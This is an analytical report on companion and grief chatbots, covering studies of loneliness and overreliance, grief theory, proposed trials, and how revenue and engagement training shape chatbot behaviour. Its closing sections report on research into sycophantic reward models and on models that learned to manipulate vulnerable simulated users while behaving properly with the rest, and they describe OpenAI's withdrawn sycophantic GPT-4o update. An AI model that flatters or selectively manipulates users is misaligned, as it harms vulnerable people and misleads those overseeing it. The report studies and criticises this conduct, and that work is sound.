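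The correction cannot account for unmeasured reasons for dropping out. For example, a man who found a partner and gave up both Prolific and Character.AI would have dropped out because his life had improved. Heavy users, the people most important to the study, were less likely to return. The simple averages are also misleading, because average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second figure describes a smaller group that had been less happy from the start.

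### Studies that can separate the two explanations

Random assignment is the best way to tell whether chatbot use affects loneliness or loneliness affects chatbot use. Without it, researchers can survey the same people several times and check whether changes in chatbot use come before or after changes in loneliness. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. The surveys were four months apart, and 979 people completed all four (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

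On a single-question measure of emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated later used chatbots more, and people who increased their use later felt more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. They accounted for events such as breakups and moves, but not for smaller upsets such as a quarrel with a close friend.

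A quasi-experiment approximates random assignment, often by comparing people who took up a product with similar people who did not. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) reports research that used this method on social media data. Such comparisons depend on how similar the groups are, and someone may turn to a companion because of a problem that never appeared in their posts.

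Researchers would do better to study a change in access that has nothing to do with users' moods. If an app raised its minimum age to 18, for example, they could compare 17-year-olds who had just lost access with 18-year-olds who had kept it. If an app introduced unprompted messages in one country before another, they could compare users in the two countries before and after the change. Companies hold the usage records these studies need, so a regulator might have to make the companies share them.

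### What severe cases look like

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 Character.AI and Replika chat histories donated by 110 adults, none of which consisted only of role-play. It found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the histories and harm connected with the chatbot in 12 of them (10.5%).

The first figure includes a lot of ordinary attachment. The most common sign was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and one user was counted for asking it about its "life as a spy". Ruth would count too. The more worrying signs were much rarer. Emotional dependence appeared in 16 histories. In five, users told the chatbot that they did not need to talk to anyone else, and in one, a user returned to it compulsively.

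The 12 harm cases also vary widely. One was a short, awkward exchange in which a chatbot tried to befriend an unwilling user. Another user felt guilty about having cheated on a partner, which the chatbot does not seem to have caused. But one woman in a romantic relationship with a chatbot called Alaric said it had helped keep her alive. She felt guilty for not spending enough time with it and feared that it no longer cared whether she came back. Another woman told her chatbot that she hated herself and could not afford a therapist. Replika asked a man for his name when he turned to it just after learning that his wife of 20 years was cheating on him.

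In earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues review, users described conflict, withdrawal, tolerance and relapse, as well as lost sleep and disrupted schoolwork. Of these, relapse points most clearly to addiction. But people who delete an app without difficulty have little reason to write about it, so accounts of quitting overrepresent those who struggled. In the one-year study, 108 of the 439 people who returned for the follow-up had stopped using Character.AI. More intensive users were more likely to continue, while using the app mainly for companionship made no detectable difference. The survey did not establish how hard it was for people to stop.

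The most serious cases involve deaths. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. His mother, who sued the maker of Character.AI, alleges that he had become deeply attached to one of its characters, experienced it as a romantic partner, and had withdrawn from offline activities.

Researchers cannot estimate the rate of severe harm from these cases. To do that, they would need to know how many people were harmed and how many were at risk, and to look for harm in the same way across that whole group. But chat donors are volunteers, people who write about quitting chose to do so, and lawsuits become known because something terrible happened. A regulator can still use the cases to decide which harms to count.

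### The evidence that companions help

The most direct evidence of benefit comes from experiments on loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities and measured their loneliness before and after.

| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
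| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

In a 2023 experiment, a chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, and more than participants had expected. This is an impressive result for a model that is now very old. In a later experiment, people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week also became less lonely. Another experiment suggested that the relief came mainly from feeling heard. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), still reports that only talking to a person worked as well as talking to the chatbot.

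The apparent size of the benefit depends on the comparison. The chatbot did almost 12 points better than sitting alone for 15 minutes without any device, but sitting alone made people lonelier. Its advantage over YouTube was less than four points. The working paper reports that the chatbot group improved significantly and the YouTube group did not, but that doesn't test whether one group improved more than the other. The analysis included only 227 of the 601 people recruited. Most of the rest were excluded because of a confusing comprehension question, and the results held when the researchers put those people back in.

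Human company can also do better than it did in this experiment. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes research in which first-year university students gained more from texting another person than from texting a chatbot. The researchers suggest that people also need the chance to support someone else. They do not conclude that chatbots are harmful, and the one they tested seemed to ease negative mood. For someone with nobody to text, it is more relevant to compare a chatbot with an evening alone than with human company.

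*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) makes a much larger claim. It surveyed 1,006 adult students using Replika, and thirty of them (3%) wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Nobody had asked them about this, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. Even if only one in ten of them was right, Replika would have prevented three suicide attempts, a benefit that few harms in this section are serious enough to outweigh.

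However, the survey had no follow-up and no comparison group of non-users. It included only people who had used Replika for more than a month, so it left out anyone who had a bad experience and quit in the first week. Students who survived a crisis may credit whatever they were using at the time, and students whom the chatbot failed may be missing from the sample. In late 2021, when the survey took place, Replika included dialogues written by clinical psychologists and referred people who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. A companion without those features might not have the same effect.

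Students were about three times as likely to say that Replika had encouraged their contact with other people as to say that it had replaced that contact (23% against 8% among those who did not report an averted suicide attempt). Most reported neither effect. This result conflicts with the idea that chatbots take time away from friends, but it depends on users' own judgement of what they would have done without Replika.

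In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 14 of 59 Replika users said they had started using the app to combat loneliness. One was a 22-year-old man alone in hospital, and a few others had health problems that limited their mobility. For some of them, the realistic alternative was no conversation at all. Their answers establish that the need was real, but not that Replika met it or continued to meet it.

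### Benefit and risk for three kinds of user

A drug regulator judges a medicine for a particular group of patients, considering how serious their condition is, what other treatments they have, and how large and certain the benefits and harms are. Companion chatbots need to be judged the same way, because outcomes differ so much between users. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people who had romantic relationships with AI, concluded that the same systems intensified users' existing emotional states, with good, neutral or bad results. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites a survey in which attachment to a chatbot was associated with greater well-being but also with a less clear sense of self.

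**An isolated adult** has the most to gain. Loneliness is a serious condition, and the experiments suggest that a chatbot, which is available at any hour, relieves it for at least a week. The main risk is that this relief makes it easier to avoid people, as Owen did. Folk and Dunn's results give some support to this worry, and the one-year study adds a little more. A regulator would probably accept the risk for someone housebound, who has few alternatives, and be more hesitant about someone who has friends but finds them tiring. In either case, it would want to check after a few months whether the person was seeing others less. The long-term balance is uncertain, but the need is so great that withholding the product would also do harm.

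**A teenager** presents a different problem because the main studies of users in this section recruited only adults. Regulators do not assume that a medicine tested in adults will be safe or effective in children, and there is at least as much reason for caution here. A 15-year-old is still learning to handle disagreement and rejection, and a companion that always agrees offers little practice. Some teenagers have nobody else they can safely tell about abuse, their sexuality or suicidal thoughts, so a ban would also do some harm. But the benefit has not been measured in this age group, and the possible harm includes death. On that evidence, a drug regulator would not approve a companion for minors that was romantic or strongly encouraged attachment. It might consider a more limited product that directed them to human help, if the maker could show that this worked.

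**A casual user** has less to gain and probably much less to lose. In the MIT Media Lab's survey of 404 regular companion users, only 12% said they were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness, and 14% used them to discuss personal issues and mental health. Someone who chats for amusement a few times a week mostly gains enjoyment, and nothing in these studies suggests that such users are substantially harmed on average. However, regulators expect a medicine for a minor complaint to be very safe because so many people will take it. Similarly, if one in 10,000 casual companion users came to serious harm, that would be 1,000 people among ten million users.

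Casual use can also turn into companionship. In the one-year study, people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship later, whatever their original purpose. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described theirs in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217. Some of that rise may reflect which users stayed, but someone at low risk when they download the app may be at higher risk a year later.

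## Judging chatbots that imitate the dead

A widow who uses a grief chatbot may have loved the man it imitates for forty years. A regulator therefore has to ask whether the chatbot helps or hinders the way such an attachment normally changes after a death.

### How a bond changes after a death

An older view of grief, often attributed to Freud, held that mourners recover by detaching themselves from the dead person, which frees them to form new attachments. As Krueger and Osler explain, supporters of a newer theory, continuing bonds, think mourners normally keep a relationship with the dead and have to change it rather than end it.

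After a death, the mourner's bond with the person changes from an outer one to an inner one. While a husband is alive, much of his wife's bond with him consists of interactions, such as asking his opinion and hearing the answer. After his death she may still reach for the phone to call him. In time she stops expecting a reply but keeps a comforting sense of him and of what he would have said. The phenomenologist Thomas Fuchs, whose work both sides of the grief chatbot dispute draw on, describes mourners as living in two worlds, one where the person is somehow still present and one where they are gone. Grief goes well when these two worlds merge.

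*On Grief and Griefbots* describes grieving as a kind of learning. A long relationship teaches the brain to expect the other person to always be around. Memories of the death and the funeral contradict that expectation, and the brain needs time to replace it and the habits that went with it.

Some people develop prolonged grief disorder, in which intense yearning for the dead person continues to disable the mourner for at least six months after the death under the ICD-11, or at least 12 months for adults under the American manual. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews that put the rate at about 9.8% after natural deaths and 49% after unnatural ones, such as accidents, suicides and killings. Researchers could already measure a grief chatbot's effect on prolonged grief because, unlike chatbot addiction,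 it has an agreed definition, a rough base rate and established questionnaires.

### Lindemann's argument

In *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* (2022), the technology ethicist Lindemann argues that these chatbots may obstruct the change from an outer to an inner bond with the dead. She borrows an example from an earlier paper by Krueger and Osler, in which a woman called Stella talks every night to a chatbot of her dead grandmother, Jean.

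The argument begins with how people arrange their surroundings to change their mood, for instance by keeping one playlist for running and another for winding down. Stella uses the chatbot in this way, and talking to it eases her grief. But if she turns to it whenever the grief is strong, she may come to feel that she cannot cope without it.

Stella's bond with Jean also remains partly external, because she gets her sense of Jean's presence from an app, whereas an inner bond needs no device. Lindemann calls this a "continuing pseudo-bond". Because the replies sound like Jean, Stella can also half-pretend that Jean is still there and put off adjusting to a world without her. Lindemann has since described this as living in a "somewhat pretend, in-between stage", as reported in Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?*.

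If the bond depends on the app, a mourner who loses the app also loses much of the bond. Lindemann expects that mourners could feel thrown back to an earlier stage of grief if the app stopped suddenly. This is plausible, given that users of Soulmate grieved when it closed, even though their companions had never been alive.

A user who cannot bear to leave is easy to exploit. Stella would probably keep paying if the fee went up. The company could learn which conversations keep her chatting longest and steer her towards them, or have "Jean" recommend a T-shirt by saying it would look gorgeous on her. In a more extreme case, the chatbot might influence how she votes.

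Lindemann acknowledges that she had no empirical evidence about how grief chatbots affect grief. Her claim about the outer bond is the most doubtful part of her argument, because a person can have an outer and an inner bond at once. Mourners also rely on graves, photographs and old letters, and few people worry about those. Lindemann replies that a chatbot, unlike a letter, can answer new questions. The disagreement is about whether something that answers back weakens or strengthens the inner bond. The point about exploitation doesn't depend on the answer, because a company could exploit a user who felt unable to leave even if her grief was following a normal course.

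### Grief chatbots as medical devices

Lindemann proposes that regulators consider classing grief chatbots as medical devices for prolonged grief disorder rather than banning them. A maker would have to show that its product was safe and helped people with the disorder. The product would be closed to newly bereaved people and available only to those with a diagnosis, under psychological or psychiatric supervision. Users' conversations would have the stronger legal protection given to patient data.

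Lindemann's evidence that such a product might help is a single case, in which a South Korean mother with prolonged grief met an avatar of her dead daughter in virtual reality. The mother found the meeting distressing but comforting, and said that she could finally say goodbye. Lindemann points out that this was one encounter with a scripted avatar, which is very different from a chatbot that someone can talk to every night.

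The proposal would also give the product to the people who may be most likely to misuse it. Manevich and Haber (2026), in *Non-death loss and GenAI*, note that some researchers compare prolonged grief disorder to addiction because of its links to the brain's reward system. They think it is plausible, though not established, that repeated contact with a simulation of the dead person could feed an addictive craving. A mourner might then want the chatbot more and more while getting less comfort from it. The seriousness of the disorder might justify that risk if there were no good alternative, but Rosner, Rimane and colleagues (2018), in *Treating prolonged grief disorder with prolonged grief-specific cognitive behavioral therapy*, report that recent trials of therapies designed for this kind of grief had found large effects.

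Lu and colleagues asked 25 members of the public in Guangdong, China, what they thought of the medical-device idea. Opinions were divided. One participant wanted grief chatbots to be available only to specific groups, while another said everyone should have the right to use them. A third suggested that use should taper off and then stop as the mourner accepted the loss. All 25 had university degrees and none was interviewed as a user, so the study shows what some people would find acceptable but not how the products affect users.

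### The case for a chatbot that answers back

Krueger and Osler also start from continuing bonds but reach a more favourable view. They argue that a death takes away "habits of intimacy" as well as a person, such as talking things over, steadying each other's feelings and spending time together. For example, a man might come home and tell his wife about a colleague's unkind remark, and she would share his outrage or talk him out of it. After her death, a chatbot that answered in her style could restore a little of this when he most needed support and had lost the person who would normally have given it.

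They suggest that the chatbot could be a transitional object for some mourners, giving them security while they adjust. The philosophers Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben worry that people will use such chatbots to replace the dead. Krueger and Osler respond that a chatbot offers only "thin reciprocity", and that users treat the conversation somewhat like fiction.

This is a fair answer to the worry about replacement, but it doesn't settle Lindemann's worry about dependence. Stella could know that Jean is dead and still be unable to sleep without their nightly talk. Krueger and Osler also count the chatbot's constant availability as an advantage over a visit to a grave, which eventually ends, but Lindemann fears that same availability. People eventually stop using a transitional object, and researchers could check whether users of grief chatbots stop too.

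*On Grief and Griefbots* takes a position between the two. It warns that a chatbot can make someone feel the presence of a person they know is dead, and that this conflict could stop them learning to live without that person. But it also argues that an occasional, brief chat could be useful. Photographs can remind a woman what her father looked like, while a conversation might remind her how it felt to be protected by him and what she wants to offer other people. She would have to keep some distance and not expect to get him back. Some companies encourage the opposite. You, Only Virtual, for example, advertises its technology as a way to "Never Have to Say Goodbye".

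### What users have told researchers

For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues interviewed ten mourners, nine of them men, who had used chatbots to cope with grief. At least six had used theirs for less than a year. Only four or five had made the chatbot imitate the person who died, mostly with a service called Project December. The others used Replika as a friend or partner. One widower said his Replika girlfriend had saved his life, which is evidence about companion chatbots rather than grief chatbots.

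The feedback was overwhelmingly positive. Many users said they still valued their friends and families, and most saw the chatbot as a supplement to human support, although the researchers had worried that users would withdraw from other people. Several wanted to deal with "unfinished business". One man who had never been close to his father found it cathartic to have a conversation they had never managed. Another, whose fiancée had died eight years earlier, said he used a simulation of her to refresh his memory so that he could connect with the part of her that lived on in him. If he was right, talking to the chatbot strengthened his inner bond with her, as Krueger and Osler would expect. But he also warned that someone in fresh grief might use such a chatbot in a way that harmed them.

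The makers of Replika and Project December helped recruit these people, and mourners who found a chatbot upsetting and quickly deleted it were unlikely to appear in the study.

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by giving people a chatbot to try. At the University of Colorado Boulder, 16 people each had two text chats of about 20 minutes, based on their own descriptions of someone who had died. One version spoke as the dead person ("I remember when we went to the beach together"), and the other spoke about them ("She loved going to the beach with you"). The researchers varied which version came first. A member of the team passed each message to GPT-4, checked the reply and sent it on, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

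Most participants preferred the first-person version because it felt more immediate. One said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Even with the third-person version, people often wrote as though they were talking to the dead person, and several began calling the chatbot "grandma" or "grandpa" straight away. Designers therefore can't rely on the third person to stop users from treating the chatbot as the person who died.

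Participants did not much mind factual errors, but they immediately noticed wording that did not sound like the dead person. One man lost all sense of talking to his stepfather when the chatbot used a greeting his stepfather would never have used. Participants most feared contact that never ended. Many worried about how longer use might affect people, though usually others rather than themselves. One woman thought her brother could become addicted to asking why the death had happened, because no answer would ever be enough.

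Nobody in this study used a chatbot for longer than an evening, so these fears are predictions. The researchers also screened every reply, which a commercial service would not do. The paper is also careless in places. The woman who spoke of closure had lost a grandmother according to the list of participants, but a mother or a sister according to the text.

*Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) provides the best evidence on longer use. It reports interviews with 26 people in China who had used grief chatbots for one month to two years, half of them for at least seven months. Most said the chatbot gave them relief. One woman, who had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, felt forgiven after talking to the simulation, although she knew it was not real. Another compared her chatbot to a crutch that could support her for a moment. The interviews do not establish whether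 these users were on their way to stopping.

Li and Lan's most worrying finding concerns memory. Users left out unpleasant facts when they set up the chatbot and corrected it when it sounded wrong, so it became a kinder version of the person. One woman said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side. Another showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The chatbot replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf, wrapping it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had made it up.

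Invented details matter to both sides of the argument, because an inner bond with the dead is made largely of memories. A chatbot could help someone form that bond while basing much of it on events that never happened. Users would find this hard to notice, since Manning and colleagues found that people judge a reply by whether it feels right.

The interviews also show a practical problem with Lindemann's proposal. Twenty of the 26 people interviewed had used a general assistant, usually the Chinese chatbot Doubao. As with companion apps, a rule limited to products sold for imitating the dead would have missed most of these people. They could have continued describing a dead relative to an ordinary chatbot.

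### Who is missing from the studies

The three studies include 52 people, and most had not suffered the kinds of loss that carry the greatest risk. Manevich and Haber cite a large review in which the loss of a child or partner, and a sudden or violent death, predicted prolonged grief. The participants had lost the following people:

| Person lost | Xygkou and colleagues | Manning and colleagues | Li and Lan | Total |
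|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 0 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Parent or step-parent | 4 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Partner | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Child | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone else | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |

None of the participants had lost a child. Only three had lost a partner, and one of them was the widower with the Replika girlfriend, so only two had talked to an imitation of a dead partner. Good experiences among people who miss a grandparent are weak evidence of how such a chatbot would affect a mother whose son has just died.

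The studies show that some people find these conversations comforting, and that users themselves have also worried about dependence and memory. None of the studies measured grief with a standard scale or compared users with similar mourners who had no chatbot, so they cannot show whether anyone's grief became shorter or longer.

A survey by Kawashima and colleagues, as reported by Manevich and Haber, found that bereaved people who wanted to keep a digital bond with the dead had higher levels of prolonged grief about five months later. But the survey was about wanting a bond, not using a chatbot. People who yearn most for someone are likely to want a digital version of them, and yearning is the main symptom of prolonged grief disorder. The wish may therefore be a sign of severe grief rather than a cause of it.

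No controlled trial of a grief chatbot appears to have used a grief scale. *Artificial Continuing Bonds* (2025), a review of the field, describes empirical research as scarce. Lu and colleagues cite a case that matches Sewell Setzer's as a warning about grief chatbots, but his chatbot played a fictional character rather than a dead person. The evidence does not justify calling these products a treatment for prolonged grief or a cause of it.

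### A closing conversation and an open-ended subscription

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two different products as one. The first is a closing conversation, in which a mourner talks to the simulation once, or a few times over a couple of weeks, to say something left unsaid, and knows in advance when the exchange will end. The second is a subscription with no end date, which the mourner can use every night for years.

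Many of the reports of closure come from brief use. The Korean mother had one meeting, and Manning and colleagues' participants had one session each. In the study by Xygkou and colleagues, the man who finally had the conversation with his father had used the chatbot for three or four weeks, and another man, who wanted to say goodbye to a close friend, had used his for one or two weeks. These accounts are a reason to study conversations meant to bring closure, but they don't show that an ongoing subscription helps.

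A closing conversation also carries different risks, mainly immediate distress. The simulation might say something cruel or respond badly to a question such as "Did you forgive me?", and the mourner would have no later conversation to repair the harm. A therapist could prepare the person and stay with them, as the researcher did in Colorado. Dependence is unlikely after two or three sessions, and a company paid a fixed price has no reason to prolong them.

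Lindemann assumes that the mourner keeps coming back, so the risks she describes apply to a subscription. A subscription also gives invented memories more time to accumulate, and it may end without warning if the company fails. But someone whose grief returns every birthday might benefit from a chatbot that is still there, and a single session would not help with lonely evenings.

The limit would have to be part of the product, because users may want to return. After her conversation, one participant in Colorado thanked her simulated grandmother for keeping a promise to visit her after death, and asked her to come again. If the company offers that woman another session for a small fee, it is selling ongoing contact instead of a closing conversation.

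### A trial that would settle whether the chatbots prolong grief

Researchers already run randomised trials with people in severe grief, so this one would be feasible. Kaiser, Nagl and colleagues randomised 87 people to start an online writing therapy immediately or after a wait, and measured their grief with the Inventory of Complicated Grief questionnaire (*Therapist-Assisted Web-Based Intervention for Prolonged Grief Disorder After Cancer Bereavement*, 2022). Welzel, Pabst and colleagues randomised 177 people aged 60 or over to a self-help website or an active comparison (*Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement*, 2025).

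A trial of grief chatbots should recruit adults who lost someone three to six months earlier and who already want a simulation of that person. Researchers should make a particular effort to include bereaved partners and parents, exclude anyone at immediate risk of suicide, and have clinicians check on the rest. They would then randomly assign people to three groups:

- **Open-ended use:** a grief chatbot that they can use as often as they like for a year.
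- **Closing conversation:** three sessions with the same chatbot over two weeks, after which access ends.
- **Letters:** regular invitations to write to the dead person and look through their old messages and photographs, with no chatbot.

The third group matters most because its members would write letters to the dead, as therapists already ask mourners to do. They would also express their feelings and revisit the relationship, but without getting a reply. If the people with open-ended access did worse than the letter writers, the likely cause would be the chatbot's replies or their constant availability. A waiting list would be a weaker comparison because people who feel they are getting help often improve for that reason alone.

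The main outcome would be the score on the Inventory of Complicated Grief after 12 months. By then every participant would be at least 15 months past the death, so clinicians who did not know which group each person was in could also diagnose prolonged grief disorder under either manual. A three-month trial could give the wrong answer, because if the chatbot comforts people at first by letting them put off accepting the death, they would look better at three months and worse at twelve. Researchers should measure grief again at 18 months, when the open-ended group would have been without the chatbot for six months, to see whether losing it set them back.

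Two more tests would address Lindemann's argument and Li and Lan's findings. Researchers could pause some users' access halfway through the year, as they would in a trial of companion chatbots. If Stella had formed an inner bond with Jean, she should miss the chatbot without feeling that she had lost Jean again. Before the trial, participants could also write down their memories of the dead person, including several shared events and the person's faults. Researchers could compare these with accounts written a year later to see whether the chatbot had added details or removed the faults.

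The trial would need about 175 people in each group, or 525 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in grief scores, plus extra to allow for dropouts. That is about three times the size of Welzel and colleagues' trial. Detecting a rise in the disorder itself would take more people. If 10% of letter-writers and 15% of chatbot users developed it, the number needed to harm would be 20, and the trial would need nearly 700 people in each group.

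Lindemann's idea that the chatbots could treat prolonged grief disorder needs a separate trial among people who already have it. Effective therapy exists, so all participants should receive it. Half would also have a few supervised conversations with a simulation of the person they had lost, while the others would spend the same amount of time writing to that person with the therapist present.

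## Tracing how revenue shapes what a chatbot does

A company that charges a mourner every month, or shows her advertisements while she talks, can make money from her longing. Critics of companion chatbots argue that companies build products people come to depend on because dependence is profitable. For this to be true, longer use or stronger attachment must earn the company money, and the prospect of that money must change what the chatbot writes.

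### What each way of charging rewards

Engagement covers both how long people talk each day and how many months they stay, and a company may profit from only one of these. With a flat subscription, it earns the same from someone who talks for ten minutes a day as from someone who talks for five hours, but longer conversations raise its computing costs. Its most profitable subscribers are therefore people who talk a little each day and are too attached to cancel. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, appeal faded while attachment grew, so users could keep paying for a subscription after losing most of their enjoyment.

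Other apps charge for extras, such as a voice, pictures or romantic role-play. These companies profit more from users' strong feelings at the moment of purchase than from the time they spend in the app. If Replika charged for the selfie it offered Claire Boine, the offer was a sales pitch.

Advertising ties revenue most closely to conversation length, because a longer conversation leaves room for more advertisements. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found advertisements in three of the six companion apps it examined: PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai.

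A company may also let people chat for free to collect their conversations. In a 2023 post cited by Futurism, Sarah Wang, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had backed Character.AI, praised companies that could create a "magical data feedback loop" by using engagement to improve their models. This gives companies a reason to encourage long, revealing chats, but the data may sell for little. When Character.AI went up for sale in bankruptcy, bidding for the records of about 21 million users opened at $10 million, or about 48 cents a user, according to *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). An opening bid in a bankruptcy is probably a low estimate of the data's value.

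A simple formula shows the difference between subscriptions and advertising. A company's monthly profit on one user, before salaries and other overheads, is

F + (a − c) × h

where F is the subscription fee, a is the advertising revenue from an hour of chat, c is the computing cost of that hour, and h is the number of hours. Suppose that Ruth talks to her chatbot for 15 hours a month and Owen for 150. All the prices below are invented: a $10 subscription, 15 cents an hour from advertisements, and 10 cents an hour for computing.

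| User | Hours a month | Computing cost | Profit on a subscription | Profit from advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 15 | $1.50 | $8.50 | $0.75 |
| Owen | 150 | $15.00 | −$5.00 | $7.50 |

If the company charges a subscription, it loses money on Owen and has a reason to cap his messages. If it sells advertisements instead, he is worth ten times as much to it as Ruth, so it has a reason to keep him talking until two in the morning.

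Small changes in price can reverse these results. If advertisements brought in only 8 cents an hour, Owen would lose the company $3 a month. If computing costs halved, he would earn the company $2.50 on a subscription. Heavier use can also be profitable on a subscription if it makes people stay longer. If Ruth cancels after three months, she has earned the company $25.50. Someone who talks for 60 hours a month earns it only $4 a month, but $96 over two years. In the one-year study of Character.AI, more intensive users were more likely to still be using the app at the end.

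### Character.AI's losses

Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 made it possible to check this reasoning against a real company's accounts. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the app had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it. Only about 139,000 of them, or fewer than one in 140, subscribed.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media reported from a court declaration by the company's chief executive. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and about $7 million a month from January to August 2026 ($56.1 million in total). Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month and sometimes brought in less than $1 million. Revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million.

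iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026) notes that these peaks fell in different periods, so they do not show the profit or loss for any particular month. But even the best month's revenue would not have covered the average computing bill in any of the three years. Salaries and benefits added about $2.5 million a month in 2026. In August the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

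The company's computing bill in 2026 was about 35 cents a month for each of its 20 million users. Its best month brought in about 27 cents per user, so it was losing money.

Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that according to the filings, the company's business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Those who think regulation destroys useful products might still blame the lawsuits for the bankruptcy, and the company's public statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), does refer to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

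High engagement does not always make a chatbot company profitable. Character.AI had some of the most engaged users in the industry, but its revenue did not cover the cost of their conversations. Its managers still had reasons to pursue engagement. In 2023, investors put in $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, so popularity brought in money long before anyone could expect a profit. When the money ran short, the company introduced advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, which gave it more to gain from each hour of use and from users' strong emotions. Its losses also pushed it to cut costs and ration use, and some users complained about limits and worse conversations.

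Other companies have done better financially than Character.AI. Sacra's investor research, *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, estimates that Chai reached about $40 million in annual recurring revenue with more than 10 million users, partly by running smaller models. Replika has far fewer users than Character.AI but earns more from each, mainly through subscriptions. Together, companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

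Computing is also becoming cheaper. Sacra reports that an optimisation in January 2026 halved Character.AI's cost for each token, the unit of text that a model processes. The saving came too late for Character.AI, but the next company to offer unlimited chat with advertisements may make a profit on Owen. A regulator should therefore check every year or so what a company earns and spends on an additional hour of use.

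### How the incentive gets into the model

Companies train and select models using measures of what people like or what keeps them talking. Those measures can favour behaviour that makes users dependent, even if no one asked for it.

The most common measure is approval. Raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Because raters judge individual replies, they can tell whether a reply is kind, clear or flattering, but not whether a month of such replies would leave someone with fewer friends. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

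High average approval can also hide harm to a minority of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of them were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest. Real users are harder to read than simulated ones, but if the same thing happened in a real product, average satisfaction would look excellent.

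A company can also train directly for retention. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from the chatbot company Chai. Chai trained a reward model on what users did after each reply, such as whether they kept chatting. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

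The underlying model, GPT-J, has been obsolete for years, but the method would work with any model. The method also can't distinguish a reply that people enjoyed from one that ended on a cliffhanger, since both keep the conversation going.

Finally, companies test new versions on a randomly chosen share of users and release them to everyone if the figures improve. The choice of figure determines how much the heaviest users affect the result. Suppose 95 users send 20 messages a day each and five send 400 each. The five send 2,000 of the 3,900 messages, so a company that tries to raise the total is mostly responding to their behaviour. If it counted how many people came back the next day instead, those five would make up only 5% of the result.

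### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Users soon posted examples of it praising poor ideas and endorsing worrying decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had, among other changes, added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

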